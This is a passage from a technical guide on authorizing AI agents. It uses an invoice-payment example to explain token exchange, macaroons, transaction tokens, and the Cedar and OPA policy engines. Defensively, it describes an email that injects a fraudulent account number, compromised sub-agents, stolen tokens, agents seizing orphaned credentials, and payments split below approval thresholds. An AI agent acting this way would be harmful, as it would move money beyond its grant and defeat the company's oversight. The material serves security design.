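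To remove the agent permanently, the company revokes its certificates and tokens, deletes its keys and ends any authority it has passed to other agents. Removing every credential matters because, as NIST's August post warns, an agent pursuing a goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. The company keeps the agent's record, marked as retired, because the logs still refer to agent-0142, and it should never give that identifier to another agent.

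### Agents from other organisations

Maria's company cannot keep this kind of record for agents it doesn't run, such as one the supplier might use to ask when the company will pay invoice 4711. NIST's concept paper leaves the topic of untrusted outside agents for later, but companies that deal with each other online will encounter them anyway.

One approach is to register outside agents in advance. The supplier enrols its agent, and Maria's company stores the agent's public key and checks each request against it. The company then knows which agent it is dealing with and can remove it. This becomes a lot of work if every supplier has to enrol every agent with every customer, but a shared register would reduce it. The Coalition for Secure AI gives Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as an example and considers such registers suitable for closed groups with strong enrolment checks.

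The other approach is to verify claims with each request. The supplier's agent sends a short-lived signed statement that identifies the supplier, the agent and the purpose of the request. Maria's company fetches the supplier's public keys from a web address, verifies the signature and applies its own policy. The supplier can put a new agent to work without telling anyone in advance.

A valid signature shows that whoever made the statement had the right key. An impostor can create a key, publish it and sign a statement in the supplier's name, so Maria's company has to know which web address belongs to the real supplier. GoDaddy has proposed an Agent Name Service that would link agents' names to internet domains, but Maria's company would still have to check that the domain belongs to the supplier it buys from. In practice, checking claims on each request replaces a register of agents with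 a smaller register of trusted organisations.

It also requires more trust. In a comment on NIST's August post, someone from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those of its administrators and key management. If the supplier protects its signing key badly, Maria's company will accept false statements with valid signatures. The commenter has a product to promote, but the argument applies to any system in which one organisation vouches for agents to another.

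For Maria's company, a register suits a few large suppliers whose agents rarely change, and claims suit the rest. Either way, the company must still decide what an identified agent may do. The supplier's agent may see when its invoice is due, but it may not change the account in the supplier register. An agent that proves nothing about itself should get the least access. The coalition suggests restricted or read-only access for such agents, which here might mean letting them read only the instructions for submitting an invoice.

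Neither approach works if the agent poses as a person. When a customer gives a shopping agent the password to an online shop, the shop sees an ordinary login and has no claim to verify. NIST's August post says that businesses may struggle to tell agents from people, and that work on binding an agent's credentials to its user's identity is still at an early stage. John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's discussion group on identity risk, counts agents that pose as human users among the biggest risks. A shop could require agents to identify themselves, but customers will have little reason to comply if their agents then get worse service. NIST concludes that the secure method also has to be the easy one.

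### The case against a single register

The most common problem with keeping every agent in one register is that entries go out of date. Kantara's list of risks includes identities that remain after a company has retired the agent, and dormant credentials that an attacker can exploit. If every layer relies on the register, a wrong entry affects all of them. Expiry dates help because an agent stops working unless its owner renews its entry. The company can also compare the register with the logs each night and ask about agents that have been idle for months, or credentials in use that match no entry.

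The register also gives a great deal of power to whoever can edit it. An administrator could attach a new key to agent-0142, and every layer would then treat the holder of that key as the invoice agent. This resembles the attack in which A-999 was already in the supplier register. The company can limit the damage by letting each source system write only its own fields and requiring a second person to approve a new key or owner. Between companies, the problem is partly commercial, because an organisation that ran the only register for shopping agents could charge for entry or exclude a competitor's agents.

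Privacy suffers too, because the identifiers needed for investigations also make it easy to watch people. With a run number on every action, someone could reconstruct much of Maria's working day from her agent's logs. A register shared between companies would reveal more, since each lookup shows which company is dealing with whose agent. To limit this, the Coalition for Secure AI wants every organisation that shares a system to have its own identifiers and logs, which the others cannot search. Signed claims also help if the recipient keeps a copy of the issuer's public keys, because it can then verify a request without contacting the issuer.

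An outage of the register is the hardest problem to design around. If the gateway checks the register for every payment, it cannot confirm during an outage that any agent is active. Under fail-safe defaults it then refuses every request, and all of the company's agents stop at once. The coalition accepts this for highly capable agents, provided that the company has planned a fallback, such as returning the work to people. Maria would then pay the urgent invoices herself.

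Short-lived credentials make the agents less dependent on the register. If the gateway accepts a certificate that is valid for an hour, the invoice agent can keep working through a brief register outage. However, a suspended agent could also keep paying invoices until its certificate expires, unless the gateway receives notice of the suspension some other way.

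## Passing a user's authority to agents and sub-agents

The certificate from SPIRE proves to the gateway that the caller is agent-0143, the payment sub-agent, but it contains nothing about Maria. Before releasing 1,200 euros of the company's money, the gateway also needs evidence that part of Maria's authority has passed to the invoice agent and from there to the sub-agent.

An agent can act with its own rights, on a user's behalf, or as the user.

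| | Who the credential names | Example | What limits the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own rights | The agent | Updating exchange rates overnight | The agent's own permissions |
| On a user's behalf | Maria and the agent | Paying invoice 4711 | Maria's grant to the agent |
| Impersonation | Maria | Reading the mailbox with her login | Whatever the credential lets Maria do |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) uses the term *delegation* when an agent acts on a user's behalf but keeps a separate identity. Under *impersonation*, whoever receives the credential cannot tell the agent from the user. Impersonation with a token is safer than lending a password because the issuer can limit the token to certain operations, a short time or a single use, but the logs still show only the user's name.

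An agent that has its own rights must keep them separate from its users' rights. Suppose the payment sub-agent reconciles the company's accounts every night, so it is allowed to read every balance, including the payroll balance, which Maria is not allowed to see. If Maria asks for the payroll balance and the sub-agent presents its own credential to the gateway, she will get the balance. The same problem arose when Hardy's compiler used its own licence to write in SYSX while carrying out a user's request. For Maria's requests, the sub-agent should present a credential issued for her, and the gateway should base its decision on that credential alone.

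### A token for invoice 4711

A simplified version of such a credential might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "auth.company.example",
  "sub":   "maria",
  "act":   { "sub": "agent-0143",
             "act": { "sub": "agent-0142" } },
  "aud":   "bank-tool.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp":   "09:10"
}
```

The authorization server ("iss") signs the token, so any change to it can be detected. Maria is the *subject*, the person whose authority the token carries. The *actor* is the principal now using that authority, here the payment sub-agent. The inner entry records that the invoice agent acted before it. The *audience* is the only service that should accept the token. The *scope* names the permitted kind of operation, and the token expires at 09:10.

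The payment rule's first condition requires the sub-agent to act for a clerk through the invoice agent, but a gateway that follows the standard cannot use the inner entry to check this. Jones and colleagues specify that a service receiving the token must base its access decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. The gateway can therefore confirm Maria and agent-0143, but the authorization server has to check the route between them before it issues the token, for example by granting "payments:create" to agent-0143 only when the invoice agent has handed over the task.

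### Token exchange

The sub-agent gets this token through token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardized in 2020 as RFC 8693.

1. The invoice agent sends the sub-agent its task, with a token that names Maria as subject and the invoice agent as actor.
2. The sub-agent sends that token to the authorization server as the *subject token*. It adds its own credential as the *actor token* and asks for the scope "payments:create" at the bank tool.
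3. The server validates both tokens. The subject token may contain a field called "may_act", which names a party that may act for Maria, and the server can compare this with the actor token.
4. If company policy allows the delegation, the server issues the new token.
5. The sub-agent presents the new token to the gateway.

The actor token is optional. Without it, the server can only issue a token that impersonates Maria, and even with it, the server may leave the actor out of the token it issues. The server also doesn't have to make the sub-agent authenticate itself for the exchange. If it doesn't, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

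The standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so whether it is depends on the server's policy. A client can also accidentally ask for more than it needs, because a request that lists several scopes and services covers every scope at every service. If an agent wants to read mail and write payments, and asks for "read" and "write" at both services, it has also asked for permission to write mail.

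### Cross App Access

Token exchange is simplest when one authorization server issues all the tokens. Suppose another firm runs the company's order system as a cloud service with its own authorization server. In the ordinary OAuth flow, Maria would approve the agent on that service's consent page. The company's identity provider, which employees use to sign in to all their applications, would have no record of the connection.

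*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) routes the connection through the identity provider instead. This approach, informally called Cross App Access, works only if the order system already relies on the same identity provider for sign-in.

1. Maria signs in to the invoice agent through the identity provider, and the agent receives a signed statement of who she is.
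2. The agent exchanges this statement at the identity provider for a grant addressed to the order system's authorization server. The identity provider issues the grant only if the company allows this agent to use the order system for Maria.
3. The agent presents the grant to the order system's authorization server. That server applies its own policy, and may narrow or refuse the request before it issues an access token.
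4. The agent uses the access token to read the orders.

Maria sees no consent page for the order system because the company has already decided which agents may connect to it. This suits a workplace, where the data belongs to the company. It also means the grant is evidence of the company's permission, not of anything Maria asked for that morning.

Blocking the agent at the identity provider may not stop it immediately. In the draft's AI agent example, the grant lasts five minutes but the resulting access token lasts 24 hours. If the company blocked the agent at 09:10, the agent could get no new grants, but a token issued at 09:05 could keep working until the next morning unless the order system revoked it.

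Parecki and colleagues do not intend their design for transfers of authority inside one company, such as from the invoice agent to the payment sub-agent. They forbid an identity provider from issuing access tokens in exchange for its own grants within one domain, because this could accidentally widen the agent's authority. Each grant is also valid for only one authorization server, so if the order system needed data from a separate warehouse service, that connection would require a new grant. The design is mainly for programs that can keep a secret, so an agent on a colleague's laptop would normally have to use the consent page.

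Cross App Access is a specific version of a more general mechanism, in which a client can use a signed grant from one organisation's server to get an access token from another's. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) specifies this mechanism but leaves many details open.

### Fixing the details of a payment

Behind the gateway, the payment may pass through several more programs, such as a ledger service and the program that connects to the bank. If they all received the sub-agent's access token, an attacker who controlled any one of them could reuse it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the gateway exchange the access token for a signed *transaction token*. This token records who started the transaction and any details that must not change, and it normally lasts minutes or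 less. Every program in the chain receives the same transaction token. If an attacker took over the ledger service and requested a transfer of 12,000 euros, the bank connector could detect the change because the token records 1,200.

A transaction token does not narrow authority at each step, because every program receives the same token. It suits services with fixed jobs better than agents that choose their own next action. It protects only the details the gateway put into it. If the sub-agent's call already contained A-999 and the gateway let it through, the token would protect A-999 from alteration. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding fields for the agent that performs an action and for the person or system that started the agent.

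An ordinary scope such as "payments:create" leaves the amount and the recipient open. *Rich authorization requests*, which the IETF has published as RFC 9396, let a client describe the access it wants in a structured object:

```
{ "type": "supplier_payment",
  "invoice": "4711", "max_amount": 1200, "account": "A-100" }
```

The authorization server can copy the approved object into the token so that the gateway can compare it with the tool call. Cross App Access has an optional field for such objects.

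These specifications have reached very different stages, so a company that adopts the newer ones should expect changes.

| Specification | Latest version | Status in early October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | RFC 8693 | Published standard |
| Rich authorization requests | RFC 9396 | Published standard |
| Chaining across domains (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | 19 July 2026 | Approved and waiting for the RFC Editor |
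| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | 30 July 2026 | The working group has reached consensus and plans to submit it in December |
| Cross App Access (Parecki and colleagues) | 21 May 2026 | The working group is still developing it |
| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | April 2026 | Individual proposal with an expiry date of 6 October |

### Effective authority

The sub-agent's authority depends on Maria's grant as well as on its own token. Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permissions along its delegation chain, counting only those that have not expired. If Pᵢ(t) is the set of unexpired permissions that member *i* of the chain holds at time *t*, then

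A(t) = P₁(t) ∩ P₂(t) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ(t).

Maria may pay any due invoice up to 5,000 euros. The invoice agent may pay up to 2,000 euros on her behalf, and it has given the sub-agent permission to pay invoice 4711, up to 1,200 euros, until 09:10. The sub-agent's limit for that invoice is therefore 1,200 euros, the smallest of the three amounts, and it may not pay any other invoice.

| Request | Maria | Invoice agent | Sub-agent | Decision |
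| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice 4711, 1,200 euros, at 09:05 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allow |
| Invoice 4711, 1,500 euros, at 09:05 | Allowed | Allowed | Over the limit | Deny |
| Invoice 4712, 900 euros, at 09:05 | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong invoice | Deny |
| Invoice 4711, 1,200 euros, at 09:15 | Allowed | Allowed | Expired | Deny |

The intersection also limits the effect of mistakes further down the chain. If the invoice agent mistakenly gave the sub-agent a limit of 3,000 euros, the sub-agent could still pay only 2,000, provided that the intersection includes every grant and not just the last one.

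The request for 1,500 euros may be legitimate, for example if the supplier corrected its invoice. The sub-agent cannot raise its own limit, so it has to return the task to the invoice agent, which has enough authority to issue a new grant for 1,500 euros. But the invoice agent might issue that grant because of a sentence in an email. The new chain would be just as valid, and the company would depend on the payment rule's third condition, which compares the amount with the order.

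To compute an intersection, the company has to describe every grant in the same terms. Maria has no direct access to the bank's API, and the sub-agent has no position in the accounts department, so their technical permissions do not overlap. The grants overlap only if they describe business operations, such as "pay this invoice up to this amount". The tool server can then hold the technical right to call the bank's API.

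Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge when several agents work together. Suppose the sub-agent also works for a trainee who may pay up to 500 euros. Intersecting all the grants at the gateway would limit Maria to 500 euros as well, while combining them would let the trainee spend up to Maria's limit. The sub-agent therefore needs a separate token for each task, and the gateway has to evaluate each delegation chain separately.

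### How macaroons enforce attenuation

With token exchange, the authorization server has to narrow the token at each step. A *macaroon*, a token format from 2014, lets its holder narrow it without contacting the server. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short signature from a secret key and a message. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the signature.

The server starts with a root key *K* and an identifier for the new macaroon. It adds a condition, which the format calls a *caveat*, and uses the earlier signature as the key for the next one:

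s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "for maria, amount ≤ 2000")

The invoice agent receives the identifier, the caveat and s₁. Before passing the macaroon to the sub-agent, it adds a caveat of its own:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "invoice = 4711, amount ≤ 1200, before 09:10")

The sub-agent receives the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁. The gateway verifies the macaroon by recomputing the signatures from *K* and comparing the last one with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

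To delete the second caveat, the sub-agent would have to present s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. If it changed 1,200 to 1,500 in the text, the signatures would no longer match. It could add a third caveat allowing up to 1,500 euros, but the gateway enforces all the caveats, so the lower limit would still apply. The signatures enforce the same intersection as the formula.

This saves a call to the server at each step, but the gateway needs *K* to check a macaroon, and anyone who has *K* can create new ones. Anyone who copies a basic macaroon can also use it, unless a caveat ties it to a particular process. Unlike token exchange, this method gives the server no record of which sub-agent received the macaroon, because the invoice agent can narrow it without contacting the server.

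### Testing a broker for delegated authority

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) combine these methods in a broker that issues tokens and checks every tool call. They assume an attacker controls everything the agent's model writes and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product called LLM Shield based on the same principles. The broker they tested is a separate program of about 160 lines, which they have not released.

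Dantuluri and Sundi first checked whether three popular agent frameworks limit delegated authority by default. For LangGraph, they ran a real workflow with a script in place of the model. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. None had a built-in limit, and their makers don't claim one, since the frameworks are not authorization systems. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, so this finding does not rest on the vendor alone.

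They also read the July 2026 specification of MCP and found that it covers some requirements, such as short-lived tokens, but does not narrow authority at each step. Their detailed ratings of MCP are less dependable, because they rate its support for revocation as partial when comparing frameworks but as absent when comparing standards.

The broker ties each token to the process that received it, narrows the token's permissions at each step and records its place in the chain. In the tests, it blocked four kinds of attack: misuse of a legitimate agent, theft of a token, escalation of privileges and takeover of a sub-agent. The researchers also built a comparison system with one broad token and no outside checks, and all four attacks succeeded against it. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

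The most useful test measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the broad token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that both numbers depend on the choice of scenarios. With the broker, the sub-agent's reach depended on the size of its task rather than the size of the company's systems, and this finding carries over to other systems.

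Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each exchange 5.4. A real deployment would add network delay. The tests used no live model, so they did not measure how often an agent could still finish its work under these limits. The results also depended on secure identities, since the stolen token worked when the researchers let an attacker present the victim's SVID.

A broker of this kind can refuse misuse only if it falls outside the grant. It would stop the payment sub-agent from reading the mailbox, but it would stop a payment to A-999 only if the grant specified which account to pay.

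### Where the chain breaks

The simplest failure occurs when the sub-agent leaves out the actor token, so the gateway receives a token that names only Maria. Cross App Access has a place for an actor token but does not define how a server should process it. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could combine Maria's valid token with the token of an unrelated agent to obtain a grant that overstates what that agent may do.

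In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor. His April draft separates three names that developers easily confuse: the registered client, the person who authorized the action, and the actor that carries it out. Until such a profile becomes standard, a company can make its own gateway reject tokens for agent work if they do not name an actor.

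The delegation chain may not begin with a verified identity. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, examined 7,973 live servers and found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. Anyone can call these tools, and no token connects the call to a user.

A scope too coarse to name the recipient is a problem even when every identity is correct. A rich authorization request can specify the account, but if the invoice agent fills it in after reading the supplier's email, the authorization server might sign a token for A-999. The server should take the account from the supplier register, or at least check the requested account against it.

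Much of the information in the chain loses its meaning when it passes to another organisation. The name agent-0142 refers to an entry in the company's own register, which the supplier cannot look up. A transaction token is valid only within one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security controls. The outside authorization server also applies its own policy, so Maria's company cannot be sure that it will enforce the "up to 1,200 euros" limit.

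Several drafts would carry the delegation chain further. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field with a verifiable record of every delegation. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries evidence of the chain to the next authorization server, so the user does not have to sign in again. Both are individual proposals, and the March version of Liu and colleagues' draft was set to expire on 18 September.

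Revoking an agent's token may also leave a sub-agent's token valid. Suppose the finance department suspends the invoice agent at 09:05 and revokes its token. The sub-agent had already exchanged that token at 09:02 for one that lasts until 09:10, so it may keep its access for another five minutes. In the standard by Jones and colleagues, an exchange is a single event that creates no lasting link between the tokens. A server may pass on a revocation, but the standard does not require it.

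A five-minute gap may be tolerable, but the gap can be much longer. The server may give the sub-agent a refresh token, which lets it obtain new tokens after the original credential has stopped working. A transaction token may also outlast the token it came from if the issuing service's policy permits. In both cases the sub-agent could keep authority it should have lost under Tallam's definition.

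*Cascading revocation* closes this gap. The issuer records which token each new token came from. When somebody revokes the invoice agent's token, the issuer also invalidates every token derived from it, and the gateway checks that a token is still valid before accepting a call. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker works this way, and it rejected a token whose parent they had revoked. With macaroons, a gateway can block the identifier that all derived copies share. This is quick, but it also stops copies the invoice agent has made for other tasks.

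### What Maria wanted

Even an unbroken chain does not show that Maria wants a particular payment. Suppose the goods on invoice 4711 arrived damaged, and Maria told the supplier by phone that she would not pay until it replaced them, but forgot to tell the agent. The invoice is due and matches its order, every token is valid, and 1,200 euros is within every limit, so the sub-agent makes the payment and Maria loses her leverage over the supplier.

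Tallam accepts this kind of limit, since the proposed architecture governs delegated action and not the model's behaviour. The intersection is still worth enforcing because it caps the loss even if no one detects the mistake or attack. But a company that treats a valid chain as proof of the user's intention will approve some payments it should have questioned.

Deriving the grant from the request itself can bring it closer to the user's intention. Dantuluri and Sundi describe PAuth, a system that works out from the user's words what each step should involve. A service can then verify that a value came from a legitimate step and not from injected text. For Maria's request to settle the invoices due this week, the account number would have to come from the supplier register. This would stop the payment to A-999 but would not help with the damaged goods, because she didn't mention them in her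 request.

The company could also limit each grant to one invoice, one amount and one account. Maria would then have to approve every payment, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. For routine invoices, it makes more sense to let her record exceptions in a system that the decision point checks. If she marks invoice 4711 as disputed in the order system, and the company's rule does not count disputed invoices as due, the gateway will refuse the payment even though the sub-agent's token is still valid.

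## Turning the facts of several layers into one policy decision

If Maria marks invoice 4711 as disputed, the gateway can refuse the payment only if the decision point checks the order system as well as the token. Other relevant facts are also spread across layers. The host program may have a record of where the account number came from, the tool call contains the amount, and the runtime can supply evidence about the process. The company has to bring these facts together before a policy can use them.

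### What the decision needs

For the payment requested in the supplier's email, the decision point would need the following.

| Input | Value for this payment | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal chain | Maria, agent-0142, agent-0143 | Authorization server, register of agents |
| Action | Transfer | Tool call |
| Resource | Invoice 4711, due, with an order for 1,200 euros | Order system |
| Arguments | 1,200 euros, account A-999 | Tool call |
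| Data origin | The account number came from an email | Host program |
| Session history | Mailbox read, no payments yet in this task | Host program, gateway log |
| Runtime state | Approved version in its own container | Attestation service |

These sources are not equally reliable. An attacker who controls the host program could report that A-999 came from the supplier register, so the decision point should look up the account in the register itself and use the reported origin only as a possible further reason to refuse.

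Tallam would also give the decision point the agent's plan, so that it can refuse a harmful sequence of steps before the first one runs. This suits CaMeL, where the plan is a program that other software can read. For most agents this is not possible, as Tallam acknowledges, because they choose each call after seeing the previous result.

### The request and the answer in AuthZEN

A gateway and a decision point from different suppliers need a common format for these facts. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0*, usually called AuthZEN, defines one. The final version dates from 12 January 2026, according to pkg.go.dev's *authzen* (2026), the page of an open-source implementation. In a draft of the standard, the OpenID Foundation (2025) requires every request to have a subject, an action and a resource, and makes a fourth part, the context, optional. A request for this payment might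 look like this:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "agent-0143",
                "properties": { "for": "maria", "via": "agent-0142" } },
  "action":   { "name": "transfer",
                "properties": { "amount": 1200, "account": "A-999" } },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "4711" },
  "context":  { "time": "09:05", "account_origin": "email",
                "paid_in_task": 0, "attested": true }
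}
```

The decision point might answer:

```
{ "decision": false,
  "context": { "reason": "account differs from supplier register" } }
```

An early draft of AuthZEN (OpenID Foundation, 2024) defines only two answers for a successful evaluation: "true", which means the action may go ahead, and "false", which means the enforcement point must block it. The answer can also carry extra information, such as the reasons or requests for stronger authentication shown in examples from the Dutch government's AuthZEN profile, published by Logius.

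AuthZEN provides a place for each fact, but the company chooses the fact's name, such as "account_origin". If the gateway sends "source" and the policy expects "account_origin", the request is valid but the policy does not receive the fact. An industry or a government can reduce such errors by agreeing on a profile that standardizes the names.

Maria has to confirm the 2,600-euro invoice before it is paid. The *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a way to handle such cases with only yes-or-no decisions. The decision point returns "false" but indicates that the gateway may request access. The gateway submits the request and receives a handle for tracking it while Maria considers the payment. If she approves, the decision point evaluates the payment again, so her approval does not override the rest of the policy. The profile is a first draft from June 2026.

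### How Cedar and Open Policy Agent reach an answer

AuthZEN does not prescribe how the decision point reaches its answer. Two common choices are Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, and Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose engine whose language is called Rego. In Cedar, a simplified version of the payment rule could be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"agent-0143",
  action == Action::"transfer",
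  resource is Invoice
) when {
  context.via == "agent-0142" &&
  context.clerk_active &&
  context.amount <= context.grant_limit &&
  resource.status == "due" &&
  context.amount == resource.order_amount &&
  context.account == resource.registered_account
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.account_origin == "email" };
```

The decision service collects the invoice's details and Maria's status and passes them to Cedar with the request, because Cedar does not fetch facts itself. Cedar allows an action only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, whatever order the rules are in. For A-999, the last condition of the permit rule is false and the forbid rule applies, so Cedar denies the payment. For A-100, where the account's origin is the register, only the permit rule applies, so Cedar allows the payment.

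If a rule's condition refers to a missing fact, Cedar reports an error and ignores the rule. When the registered account is missing, the permit rule doesn't apply and Cedar denies the payment. But a missing "account_origin" stops the forbid rule from blocking anything. A cautious author would therefore require a trusted origin in the permit rule, so that a missing origin also leads to denial.

OPA evaluates Rego rules against the request and any other data the company has loaded, and returns a JSON value. The value isn't limited to true or false. For the 2,600-euro invoice, it could be "ask Maria", provided the gateway has instructions for this answer. If no rule applies and the policy author has not set a default, the result is undefined, and the gateway has to treat it as a refusal.

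Tallam argues that engines like these were designed for a different problem. They evaluate one request at a time, for a single principal, and keep no record of earlier ones. Tallam also describes their output as Boolean, which is truer of Cedar than of OPA. A company can store the history elsewhere and include it in each request, as the "paid_in_task" field does, but Tallam expects this workaround to cause correctness and performance problems. The concern about correctness is justified when payments arrive together, because they can overrun a shared budget.

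Some policies also attach a duty to a permission. For example, the company might allow payments over 1,000 euros on condition that the treasurer receives notice within an hour. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a proposal from the vendor SuperAgentX AI, write the result of such an evaluation as

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ),

where *q* is the request, Π is the set of policies, *d* is the decision and Γ is the set of duties that come with it.

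In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) present AgenticRei, a prototype that returns duties with its decisions. They say that XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permissions and prohibitions, but XACML also has obligations, as Raghav and colleagues note. Their narrower complaint, that these systems do not track whether anyone has fulfilled a duty, is more convincing. AgenticRei adds the duty to the tool's result and leaves the agent to carry it out, and a separate component raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. Since a model can ignore text in a tool result, it would be safer for the gateway to notify the treasurer directly.

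AgenticRei also lets one rule take priority over another. Suppose the company forbids payments to new accounts, except when the treasurer has signed a waiver. The policy can name the treasurer as the only acceptable issuer of the waiver and rank the exception above the prohibition. Joshi and colleagues say that engines with a flat list of rules cannot express a similar policy. Cedar can reach the same outcome with an "unless" clause in the forbid rule, but whoever maintains that rule must know about every exception. The evidence for AgenticRei consists of worked examples and preliminary timings, and the prototype simulates credential verification.

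### Four correct checks and a wrong result

Tallam argues that policy should be "composed, not federated". In a federated arrangement, each layer applies its own policy, so a company does not need to collect all these facts. But when each control decides using only part of the context, all of them may allow an action that violates the policy as a whole.

Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to read the supplier's confidential price list to check an invoice, and to send poor scans to a hosted text-recognition service. To keep prices from leaking, the company forbids the agent to contact any outside service after it has read the list. During one task, the agent reads the list and then sends a scan to the service.

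| Check | Fact it uses | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The agent may read the price list | Allow |
| Identity | The agent may use the hosted service | Allow |
| Endpoint | The agent is running its approved version | Allow |
| Network | The service is on the list of approved hosts | Allow |
| Whole policy | The agent read the price list before contacting the service | Deny |

Stricter settings do not solve the problem. The company wants to let the agent read or send, but not do both in one task. The data check controls only reading, and the network check controls only sending. If both checks allow their action, the agent can read and send in the same task, and if either check forbids its action, the agent loses legitimate work.

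The example shows that the checks need to share a fact, but not that they need a single decision-maker. If the data check labelled the agent's process after the process read the price list, and the network check could read that label, the network check could refuse the connection by itself. ActPlane works much like this within one operating system. Tallam's argument is stronger for a rule that depends on many facts, because without a single decision-maker every layer would need access to the others' records.

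### One decision with several outcomes

In Tallam's architecture, a single policy decision point, separate from the agent's model, evaluates each action against the principal chain, the plan, the session and earlier decisions. Tallam calls it the reasoning plane. It then sends a directive to each of the other four planes: network, identity, endpoint and data. If an agent had to upload the scan of invoice 4711, the network plane would open a connection to the hosted service, the identity plane would issue a short-lived credential for it, the endpoint plane would admit only the approved container, and the data plane would release only the scan. Each plane reports whether it carried out its directive, and the reports go into one record with the decision.

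The component can do more than allow or deny. Tallam defines six ways to intervene.

| Outcome | Effect | Possible use by Maria's company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition resolves | Hold a transfer while the system rechecks Maria's grant |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to a higher authority | Have Maria confirm the 2,600-euro invoice |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Remove access to outside services after the agent reads the price list |
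| Modify | Rewrites the proposed action | Strip other suppliers' details from a payment notice |
| Defer | Waits for a stated condition until a deadline | Wait for the attestation of a new container |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state and reverses effects where possible | Reopen an order that the agent closed by mistake |

Pause and defer overlap considerably, since both wait for a condition and can have a time limit. The list also has no option for outright refusal. Tallam represents refusal as a pause that never ends, but a company would do better to add "deny" so that the agent can look for another way to finish its task.

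Tallam allows an action to begin before some planes have finished carrying out their directives, with a rollback if one of them fails. Rollback cannot recover a completed bank transfer, because the recipient may already have spent the money, so every plane should confirm before a payment begins. In a banking example, Tallam has a person approve each transfer because it is irreversible. Requiring that approval at Maria's company would remove most of the benefit of automatic payments up to 2,000 euros.

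Tallam also proposes attaching approval to an action's effect instead of its name. If the company requires Maria's approval only when the "transfer" tool moves more than 2,000 euros, the agent could pay out 2,600 euros through a refund tool without her approval. A rule that covers every tool able to move money would prevent this. The company would still need a limit on the total, since the agent could split the payment into amounts below the threshold.

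The reference implementation covers only the core of the policy engine. It computed the correct authority for a delegation chain in every trial. Its records were complete enough to reconstruct what had happened, and their protection against tampering worked as designed. Tallam did not test a full system on a live agent benchmark, so nobody has yet measured whether one combined decision stops more attacks than separate checks, or how much legitimate work it blocks. Tallam argues for the architecture's main guarantees but does not prove them formally.

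### A shared policy with local vetoes

The owners of tools and services have good reasons to keep their own authority. The bank has its own duties on fraud and will not make a payment just because a customer's policy engine approved it. The administrators of the supplier register may know that a record is under investigation before that information reaches the central decision point.

The Coalition for Secure AI requires authorization at every hop in a chain of agents, and again at the tool, interface or data system that carries out the action. In its example of an invoice agent, the payment interface checks the agent's role, the amount and the list of approved suppliers, and requires further approval for larger payments. These checks still apply if an attacker bypasses the first gateway.

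They would also matter if an attacker took over the central decision point. Tallam places that component inside the trusted part of the system and leaves its compromise out of the main threat analysis. If every other layer only enforced the central decision, the attacker could approve a payment to A-999 and no other layer would block it.

The two approaches are less opposed than Tallam's slogan suggests. In Tallam's design, an action stops when a directive conflicts with a plane's own constraints, so each plane already has a veto. The company can make this explicit by requiring agreement:

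Final decision = C ∧ V₁ ∧ V₂ ∧ … ∧ Vₙ.

*C* is the decision under the shared policy, and each *V* is the response from a service along the route. *C* and every *V* must be "allow". The bank can therefore block a payment that the company has approved, but it cannot override the company's refusal.

A service that refuses a request should report the refusal and, where it can, the reason. Otherwise the agent may keep retrying, or the order system may show an invoice as paid when the bank has rejected the transfer. Services should also avoid keeping their own copies of the shared rules. If the finance department raises the agent's ceiling to 3,000 euros but the tool server still has 2,000, the server will block legitimate payments, although its outdated veto cannot expand the agent's authority.

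Local checks are useful only if they examine the right facts. The sample payment rule from the Coalition for Secure AI checks the roles of the agent and its user, the amount, the supplier and a risk score. It does not check the bank account, so a payment to account A-999 in the name of an approved supplier could pass unless it raised the risk score.

### When the recipient is lost in translation

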